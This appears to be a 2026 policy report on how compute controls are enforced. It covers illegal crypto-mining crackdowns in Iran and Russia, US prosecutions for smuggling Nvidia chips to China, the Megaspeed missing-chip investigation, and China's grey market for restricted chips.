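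Seizures had removed about a fifth of all illegal machines by Tavanir's figure, or a little over a third by the lower estimate. In Tehran province, the campaign had found only 104 farms with 1,465 machines, whose electricity use was about 0.24% of the lower national estimate. The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the deputy energy minister was still complaining about illegal mines and offering rewards.

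### Russia

Russia began banning mining by region on 1 January 2025, with most of the bans set to last until March 2031. The first list included Dagestan and the rest of the North Caucasus. A year-round ban in the south of Irkutsk region, in Siberia, followed that spring. The governor said an earlier winter ban there had freed 320 MW (The Moscow Times (2025)), but at about the same time irk.today (2025) reported an estimate of more than 400 MW of "grey" mining in the region. If the two figures don't overlap, the winter ban had stopped less than half of the region's mining, probably the mining that was easiest to find.

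Nikolai Shulginov, who heads the energy committee in Russia's lower house, said the regional mining bans had freed only about 400 MW nationwide and had no significant effect, according to Crypto News Navigator.

Engineers in Dagestan had the internet cut off without warning in two villages and watched the electricity load fall by 3.2 MW, which Alekseev equates to about 900 mining machines. Digital Watch noted that this is enough power for 1,500 homes, but fewer than 900 families live there. The drop is better evidence than the figure from Iran, where the war had cut the internet on a larger scale, because the cut in Dagestan was brief and little else changed. The communications regulator supported the engineers' aim but said that cutting people off broke the law, and it warned the person responsible of possible penalties.

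Dagestan's enforcers found 79 farms in 2025, Alekseev reports. Caucasian Knot, a regional news site, describes 52 farms that they have stopped since the ban began. Those farms had stolen 2.7 million kWh, and only five criminal cases followed. The average theft was about 52,000 kWh per farm, which the 100 machines in the worked example would use in six days, so either the farms were small or the utility caught them early.

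The largest test began on 15 August 2026, when a ban took effect covering Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk region. It runs to the end of 2032, according to Interfax's *Russian govt to introduce ban on cryptocurrency mining in Moscow region* (2026). The Moscow region's energy minister had estimated that mining used 1 GW from the capital's grid (Interfax's *Russian Energy Ministry publishes draft decree banning digital mining in Moscow region* (2026)), more than twice what Shulginov said the earlier bans had freed.

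### Mines the grid does not reveal

A miner who pays for electricity leaves no gap between energy sent and energy billed. This hardly matters in Malaysia, because such a miner isn't stealing anything, but it matters a great deal in a region that bans mining outright. The utility can still look for unusual bills, and a house that uses as much electricity as 1,300 of its neighbours will stand out, though a factory will not. An AI developer, who can afford the electricity, would have little reason to steal it.

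Tavanir's deputy director admitted that mines are hard to identify in large industrial areas, and a case near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, supports this. *Ущерб от работы нелегальной криптофермы под Красноярском превысил 18 млн рублей*, from Vesti.ru, describes 150 mining units in a hangar on an industrial site, where someone had tampered with the meter to make it under-record consumption. The farm ran for about half a year before the utility found it in November 2026. The utility put the unrecorded power at 5,000 MWh, which would require each unit to draw about 7.6 kW. That is twice what a normal machine uses, so either each unit held several machines or the utility overestimated the loss.

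A mine that generates its own electricity draws no power from the feeder line. Some of China's covert miners relied on private generation, and Russia now allows miners in the banned regions to operate if they generate their own electricity and get approval, ForkLog reported. This exemption makes sense for a rule meant to protect the grid, but would not for one meant to restrict the computing itself.

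Maxim Dutikov, director of the Russian firm Apeks77, told Alekseev that the authorities find illegal farms about as rarely as they solve car thefts. He thinks miners who avoid mistakes can hide quite easily and that discovery often depends on luck. He gave no data.

Some influential people may also be involved in illegal mining. In July 2026 Russian prosecutors sued a company called Medoed and its two founders, one of them an elected deputy in Krasnoyarsk, for 13 million roubles. They allege that the company ran an unregistered mining farm in a forest, disguised it as an apiary and connected it illegally to a power company's transformers (CNews, *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма*, 2026).

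Power companies are a more serious worry because the method relies on their measurements. Russia's competition authority has proposed barring them from running mining facilities or owning property used for mining, as CNews's *Электростанциям и электросетям в России запретят владеть имуществом для майнинга криптовалют* (2026) reported. A utility with its own mine could hide the mine's consumption among its ordinary grid losses, and an outside inspector would need independent meters to detect it.

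## US smuggling prosecutions: front companies, false labels and dummy servers

A power company can compare the electricity it sends out with the electricity it bills, but US export enforcers have no similar measurement for chips that have left the country. They rely on sellers' and buyers' declarations and on occasional inspections. Since 2025, federal prosecutors have charged several groups of people with falsifying declarations, deceiving inspectors, or both.

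Anyone exporting goods worth $2,500 or more from the United States must electronically declare what the goods are and where they are going, according to Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in one of these cases. Until November 2026, AI chips bound for Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no BIS licence, so smugglers could avoid licensing officers by naming a buyer there.

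Most of the detail below comes from indictments and complaints. These contain allegations, except where a defendant has admitted them.

### Janford Realtor

Despite its name, Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal. The Justice Department alleges that its two owners and their partners used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 delivered 400 A100s, older chips that are about a third as fast as H100s. The case is more interesting for its method than its size, because at 40% utilisation the 400 chips would need almost eight months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

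Suppliers are responsible for the first check on a buyer like Janford. Fortune (2025) described Janford's supplier as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors say its owner, Brian Raymond, belonged to the conspiracy. If he did, the person who should have vetted Janford already knew about the scheme. StratNews Global reported that the conspirators then used fake contracts and documents to move the goods.

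Law enforcement had uncovered the scheme by the third shipment and stopped both that one and the fourth. Together they would have sent ten HP supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200s through Thailand. The US attorney, Greg Kehoe, asked why a Tampa realty company was sending such chips to Malaysia and Thailand (FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*). A customs officer who had seen the sender's name and an honest description of the goods could have asked the same question a year earlier.

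### Hao Global and the New Jersey warehouses

Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, the company he ran near Houston, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The total includes failed attempts, so the number that reached China was probably smaller.

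Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reported that the scheme used false certificates about who would use the chips, and business addresses that were vacant office suites. The documents would have satisfied anyone who checked only the paperwork, but a visit to the addresses would have shown that the offices were empty.

The investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, is best known for fake brand labels, which are part of the charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. The Wire China reports that both have pleaded not guilty. The local news site Covering Katy treats their cases as separate from Hsu's, but the complaints connect the two men to an unnamed Houston company. That company was active in the same months as Hao Global and received at least $1.5 million from a Hong Kong logistics firm. Agents allege that Gong and Yuan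 took part in the logistics firm's smuggling network.

Gong allegedly hired workers to replace the Nvidia labels on chips in New Jersey warehouses with labels for "SANDKYAN", which agents believe is a fictitious company. The export declarations called the goods "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Officials can use a customs database to check that a declaration is complete, but not whether the goods are adapters or AI chips. Because of the new labels, someone glancing at the boxes wouldn't have seen anything to contradict the declaration either.

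The scheme came to light through the American firm that stored the goods. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the sworn statement against Gong, describes an interview on 10 May 2025 in which the firm's representative told agents that 14 pallets were in New Jersey and 26 more were on their way. The representative also gave them photographs of an opened box of Nvidia products. Unusually, the firm's orders had listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Two days after the interview, an undercover agent watched workers changing the labels. Agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy.

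Fox alleges that one of the conspirators, who thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips, offered $1 million to get them back, about 3% of the goods' value. He allegedly insisted that someone inspect them first, and Yuan helped to arrange a team of six. Nobody seems to have checked the export papers as carefully.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, founded in 2022 shortly after the controls began. Prosecutors allege that they exported restricted chips to China from October 2022 to July 2025 without applying for an export license.

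ALX had to satisfy both its supplier and customs. It bought more than 200 H100s from the server maker Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that they were for customers in Singapore and Japan, according to tech.az. Its export papers named destinations in Singapore and Malaysia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, describing a Los Angeles case that appears to be this one, explains that the papers appeared valid because neither country required a licence at the time.

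In December 2024 US customs checked an ALX shipment and found H100s and other restricted chips under a false label. Investigators then went through export records, business records and company websites and, according to the Justice Department, found at least 20 earlier shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in the same two countries. These companies move goods for others, so naming one as the recipient conceals who will use the chips.

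The payments were also suspicious because none came from the companies that supposedly received the goods. BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reported that ALX's money came from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, eleven months before customs checked the shipment. Most of the evidence against ALX therefore already existed in records, but apparently nobody compared the export declarations with the bank transfers until an inspection prompted them to.

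### Super Micro's servers

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. Each server usually contains eight Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and was a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

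Super Micro is not a defendant. The Stack reported that the company called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies and compliance controls. In August 2026, Super Micro said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how the servers allegedly reached China. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. They got the orders through Super Micro's internal approval with false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities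 in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is the firmest figure for servers that reached China, though press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. If an eight-chip server costs about $400,000, $510 million would buy roughly 1,300 servers, or 10,000 chips. An FBI official spoke only of "hundreds of servers", so the real number may be somewhat lower. Even so, about three weeks of shipments would have supplied close to the smallest cluster on which anyone would attempt a 10^26 FLOP training run.

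The alleged smugglers were probably hurrying because the AI Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, was due to take effect in mid-May 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from Liaw about an order of B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip: "Let us run fast before May 13!" If Liaw was referring to the rule, announcing it months in advance gave the alleged smugglers a deadline to beat. Any compute treaty announced long before it takes effect would create the same incentive to stockpile.

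News of other prosecutions did not stop them either. In March 2025 an executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. That August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw replied with sobbing emojis and, according to the indictment, continued working with Chang and Sun.

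Super Micro's own compliance team, one of two groups that went to inspect the servers, visited the warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing them in August 2025 and recorded 2,107. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and the defendants had set out thousands of dummies, which were non-working replicas. The indictment also says that one of the auditors was elsewhere at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia, EconoTimes reports.

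The US Commerce Department made the second visit on 19 December 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes it as a post-shipment verification, a type of end-use check, which confirms that exported goods are with the declared user. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker unpacking some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked everything. Prosecutors say Sun attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and made false statements to a Commerce officer.

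Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), published two days later. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The agreement requires him to provide information and to testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027.

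Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains a fugitive. Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but a court has yet to decide whether Liaw took part.

### Prosecutions in Taiwan and Houston

In Taiwan, the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. Those charged reportedly include Nvidia employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). At eight chips each, 74 servers would hold about 600 chips. The numbers are small next to those in the Super Micro case, but the Taiwanese case matters because many smuggling routes pass through Taiwan, where US agents can't make arrests.

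Finding a scheme doesn't guarantee a conviction. In one of five US prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed, a judge excluded key evidence, though the article doesn't identify the case.

The government's new policy of allowing some H200 sales to China has complicated the Houston case against Gong and Yuan, who are awaiting trial, because the H200 is one of the chips at issue. Allowing some sales doesn't make smuggling lawful, but it gives defendants more arguments. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House communications about the policy and indicated that he might otherwise dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the demand later that month but delayed the trial (Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026)).

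The number of prosecutions also does not measure how much smuggling investigators have found. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported in December 2026 on allegations by people inside the Commerce Department that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his deputies had obstructed investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and some investigators turned to the FBI. If these accusations are right, some schemes that BIS agents detected never reached court.

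Prosecutions also come late. ALX allegedly shipped chips for almost three years. The Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and charges followed 29 months later, in March 2026. Someone with diverted chips could have completed three nine-month training runs in that time. New cases keep appearing. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported that federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company in October 2026 over more than $300 million worth of servers allegedly smuggled to China.

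### Why the checks failed

The document checks mostly tested whether a buyer's documents agreed with one another. That catches careless people, but anyone who writes all the documents can make them agree. Facts the buyer doesn't control are more useful. For example, ALX's payments came from the wrong companies, and Hao Global's paperwork led to empty offices.

Electricity would have been a good test of Company-1. At $400,000 per server, $2.5 billion buys about 6,000 servers, with 50,000 chips in total, which need at least 50 MW to run. Super Micro could have asked which data centre had that much power available for them, then confirmed the answer with the data centre's owner or the local utility. Thousands of servers sitting in warehouses should have raised questions anyway, because stored servers earn nothing and lose value quickly, although buyers do sometimes have to wait for a building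 to be finished. The electricity test would work less well on a company such as Megaspeed, which has real data centres with real power supplies.

Counting the servers told the auditors very little. Switching on a few would have told them much more. If a share *f* of the machines are dummies and an inspector tests *n* chosen at random, the chance of missing every dummy is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a stock of 2,107 servers, this gives:

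| Share of servers that are dummies | Random tests needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | about 220 |

If prosecutors are right that the real servers had gone, testing a single machine could have exposed the deception. If only a tenth of the stock had been missing, testing 22 machines would probably have revealed it. But the inspector has to choose the machines, because a buyer who chooses them will keep a few working servers for the test. An eight-chip server also draws at least 8 kW, so the inspector needs a suitable power supply, which an ordinary warehouse may not have. If the buyer has several warehouses, inspectors should visit them on the same day, or the buyer could move the same working servers from one to the next.

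The serial numbers failed for a similar reason, because they were on stickers that could be moved to another machine with a hair dryer. Nvidia's data-centre chips also carry electronic identifiers that software can read while the chips are running. These are harder to transfer to an empty case, so the same test could confirm both that a server works and that it is the one on the invoice.

The suspects also had time to prepare for both inspections. Setting out thousands of replica servers takes longer than an afternoon. The buyer rented the warehouse, and in December one of the alleged smugglers was there to answer the inspector's questions. An unannounced visit a day earlier might have found Sun and the broker changing the labels. Surprise visits are difficult abroad because US officials generally need the host government's cooperation and have no right to force their way into a private warehouse.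 An authority that wants to make surprise visits would have to negotiate access before the chips leave, for example by making it a condition of sale.

Insiders are the hardest weakness to fix. Prosecutors allege that Janford's supplier took part in the smuggling and that one of Super Micro's founders worked against its compliance team. Taiwan's case reportedly involves Nvidia employees. It makes sense to have sellers do the first check because they know their customers better than any government does. But people who earn money from a sale have a reason to believe or help the buyer, so a regulator can't rely on their word that the chips are where they should be.

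## Megaspeed: a real data-centre company with chips unaccounted for

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, has run working data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented out the chips in them, whereas the front companies in the US prosecutions consisted of little more than paperwork. US investigators have suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China. They may be right, but no one has publicly shown where the missing chips are or exactly how many are missing.

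### Why the usual warning signs don't settle it

Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. Its main customers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Thairath Online, which summarised a Bloomberg investigation from December 2025. At the time, US rules let Chinese companies rent chips outside China, but BIS has since restricted this.

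Evidence that looked damning in other cases is therefore ambiguous here. Payments from China counted against ALX Solutions, but Megaspeed would receive a lot of money from China even if it had never broken a rule.

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) puts the deals in internal records reviewed by Reuters at about $13.3 billion for 2024 and 2025, though this total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's unit in Singapore. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) describes one entry of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and another of $1.52 billion for 440. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips (Nvidia's generation after the H100). If the systems were racks of this kind, the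 two entries cover about 76,000 chips. But the records don't identify who finally used the computing power or prove that any hardware entered China.

The electricity test is also less decisive here than it would have been for Company-1, because any chips beyond what Megaspeed's sites can power might be in China or in a warehouse until a building is ready for them.

### How many chips are missing

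Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. The usual figure for the number unaccounted for is 50,000, which would leave about 86,000 accounted for.

Reports disagree about what those 86,000 are. Epoch AI, citing Bloomberg, says Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, also cites Bloomberg but says the shortfall was in the count Nvidia gave US officials, which covered chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. In that case, the chips could be running in a Malaysian data centre and be missing only from Nvidia's count.

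MEXC reported that more than half of the imported chips, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells, but that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them when they visited Megaspeed's data centres.

If 50,000 chips did reach a single user, and each was only as fast as an H100, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months. But there are several explanations other than smuggling:

- **Storage.** Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, though it didn't say how many chips it found. Running 50,000 Blackwells takes something like 100 MW with cooling, and buildings of that size are often late.
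- **Late arrivals.** Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, the last month of the customs count. If nobody had installed or recorded them yet, they would explain about a third of the gap.
- **Double counting.** Chips that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records. No one has shown that this happened.
- **Other sites.** Megaspeed's records also cover projects in Thailand, so some chips may have gone there.

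Nvidia's explanation is that the chips are in storage, but storing them would be expensive. At the average customs value of $34,000 each, 50,000 chips cost $1.7 billion. If they stay useful for five years, each month in storage wastes about $28 million. Most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months when Bloomberg published its investigation. Megaspeed might have tolerated the waste if customers' deposits had paid for the hardware.

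Nvidia's checks also look less reliable than the company suggested. It gave Washington the names of eight data-centre operators it had visited, and two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

A gap this large is a strong reason to inspect, but it is a poor estimate of how many chips were smuggled, because late arrivals and stored chips could plausibly account for most of it, and so could diversion. Any count is also going out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that Bain Capital's data-centre business has removed Megaspeed as a tenant, so any hardware in those buildings has presumably had to move again.

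### What Nvidia knew and whom it told

Nvidia had the best chance to notice a problem early. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions from two House committees on 2 December 2026, and The Straits Times reported his answers from the transcript in *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). When Megaspeed applied to become a customer three years earlier, it had no reported revenue, and an apparent shell company had taken it over days before. Teter said Nvidia's review "did not find any red flags".

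In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a customer with billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips, on its internal "no-sell" list. Teter said he ordered this because Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks. He also said that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the decision.

Nvidia's public statements that autumn were much more reassuring. In mid-November 2025 the company told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. It also said it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Nvidia's own ban was five months old by then. The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia asked without mentioning the ban, but an official who heard only the question would have had a misleading picture.

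The ban didn't stop the supply, since the 17,544 GB300s arrived in Malaysia five months after it began. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban, but $787 million worth of new chips is hard to describe as either. The chips more likely came through an intermediary. Tom's Hardware explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other firms, not directly to the people who use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, reported that Megaspeed's records include an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US restrictions. The two values are close, so they may describe the same deal. If so, a seller's private blacklist has little effect unless its partners have to follow it.

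### Two years of investigation without charges

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a chronology on 16 November. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, the month of Nvidia's ban, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments did not disclose what the check found.

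Teter testified that US authorities had already sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

Prosecutors have not publicly charged Megaspeed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline that runs to 1 December, lists no public charges or court filings, and news reports a week later described the investigation as continuing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

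In late November 2026 the government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over concerns that they might divert hardware to unauthorised users, InternetUA reported. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never violated US export restrictions. The blacklisting came 17 months after the on-site check, but the government could have acted much sooner because a blacklisting doesn't require a conviction.

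### Did Nvidia's intervention stall the case?

A week before the official chronology appeared, the New York Times gave a less orderly account of the case's transfer. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), Commerce agents had been investigating for months when Teter emailed them asking for information about the inquiry. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The use of their superior's name alarmed the agents, though it isn't unusual for a company's lawyer to speak to investigators.

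They declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler, who told them to continue to follow procedure strictly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). Some officials still thought the contact might have tainted the case. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over.

YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) describes two further restrictions. A few weeks after Teter telephoned Kessler, someone told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. A separate order barred naming Megaspeed in communications outside the department. Commerce has not identified who gave the instruction about Nvidia. YAC News rightly cautions that the order of events doesn't prove that the call led to that instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision.

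A BIS spokesman repeated that the bureau does all its enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said Teter had called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. In their joint statement, the two departments described the handover as a normal step after the on-site check and said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. They did not mention Teter's email or a pause.

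According to the Times, officials moved the case to protect it, so "halted" is accurate for Commerce's work but not for the investigation as a whole. A company trying to avoid trouble is unlikely to have wanted a criminal inquiry instead. The alleged obstruction of other cases inside Commerce is more worrying. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that it affected dozens of investigations in 2025. In their joint statement, the departments defended their record by citing 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but that figure would not include stalled cases.

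### Jensen Huang before Congress

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent more than 11 hours with House investigators on 1 December 2026 and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He added that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

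Huang also testified that he hadn't immediately known about the no-sell listing, but Teter said he had told Huang "right away". Senator Ruben Gallego accused Huang of lying. One of the two men gave Congress a wrong account of how Nvidia handled its most serious decision about this customer, possibly because he misremembered.

Huang also had a conflict of interest. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), and he told senators that he had not volunteered it to Nvidia's board. Some US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. None of this shows that Nvidia checked Megaspeed less strictly because of the relationship, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But a regulator that relies on sellers to vet their customers needs to know about such ties.

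The government's position is also awkward. Huang resigned over the affair in November and soon returned. He told the Senate that President Trump had called him twice while he was away, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about taking him back. The administration's prosecutors need Nvidia's records and may need its employees as witnesses. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reported that Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with the Commerce Department influenced the Megaspeed inquiry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

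### Why the gap is still open

Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Lutnick about Megaspeed in October 2025, and Bloomberg published its investigation that December. A year later, the public still doesn't know whether the chips are missing.

Part of the trouble is that the police who could most easily question Megaspeed are in Singapore and enforce Singaporean law rather than US law. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed the suspected offence of making false declarations when buying servers, but warned her for knowingly playing down her role in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Its government asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and says it received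 "limited information or assistance". Singaporean police also have no powers in Malaysia or Indonesia, where the chips are located according to the customs records.

The other difficulty is that the information is split among many parties. Nvidia and its partners know what they sold, customs offices know what crossed the border, landlords know how much power each hall uses, and Alibaba knows how much computing it rents. Matching serial numbers in the sales records to the machines at every site and warehouse would probably explain most of the gap within weeks. But Megaspeed can refuse entry, as it did to Nvidia, and investigators then have to prove where the chips went.

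An authority could reverse that burden by making new supply conditional on a full count. An operator that couldn't show inspectors all its chips by a fixed date, or wouldn't let them in, could buy no more from any seller, even if nobody had proved smuggling. Nvidia's ban of June 2025 was a private version of this rule. It failed because the government didn't know about it and at least one supplier apparently kept selling.

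## China's resale market and how many chips got through

There is no public proof of where Megaspeed's missing chips are. Much more is known about what happens to smuggled chips once they reach China, because traders there sell them openly. US law forbids exporting the chips to China without a licence, but selling them inside the country is not illegal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. Sellers therefore advertise them on a grey market, outside the maker's authorised channels, and public bodies publish what they have bought.

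This evidence leaves little doubt that restricted chips reached China in large numbers, but estimates of how many differ by a factor of five or more.

### Sellers and prices

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI's list of reported deals ranges from a college student with six A100s, through companies that ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, to a broker called "Mike" with 4,800 chips.

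Some of the larger sellers were well organised. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that The Information had interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks, and that people in each one gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. He also cited a December 2024 report that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other servers. US prosecutors allege the same tactic in the Super Micro case, at an inspection a year after that report.

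Online listings suggest a large stock of controlled chips, but they are poor evidence of its size. Grunewald and Fist (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces for *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Listings that stated a quantity averaged about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist call the data "likely unreliable" because sellers may exaggerate and two sellers may advertise the same chips.

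The busiest period on record is April to July 2025, when the US had banned even the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. More than $1 billion worth of restricted chips were sold in China in about three months, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Sellers advertised on the social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and one distributor said there was no shortage. Nvidia's new B200 was the most sought-after chip.

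Prices support his view, at least for some buyers. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI thinks mark-ups of 50–100% are possible. By its figures, Mike's order cost $180 million at the manufacturer's price and $230 million on resale, a mark-up of 28%, while the price of another broker's order roughly doubled. At $30,000 a chip, doubling the price adds $300 million to the cost of a 10,000-chip cluster. That would deter a university, but probably not a large technology company or a government.

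### What public buyers disclose

Chinese public bodies often have to announce their purchases, even when the seller evaded US law to get the goods. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, draws on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001, paid 874,700 yuan in October for two H200s for its management school, or about $61,500 per chip. Shenzhen University paid about $36,000 each for three H100s. Other institutions bought A100s and A800s four or six at a time, also through Chinese suppliers.

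CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Military units have also advertised for them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* describes a search of 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. About 500 showed the military trying to get Nvidia chips, though some of those requests predate the controls.

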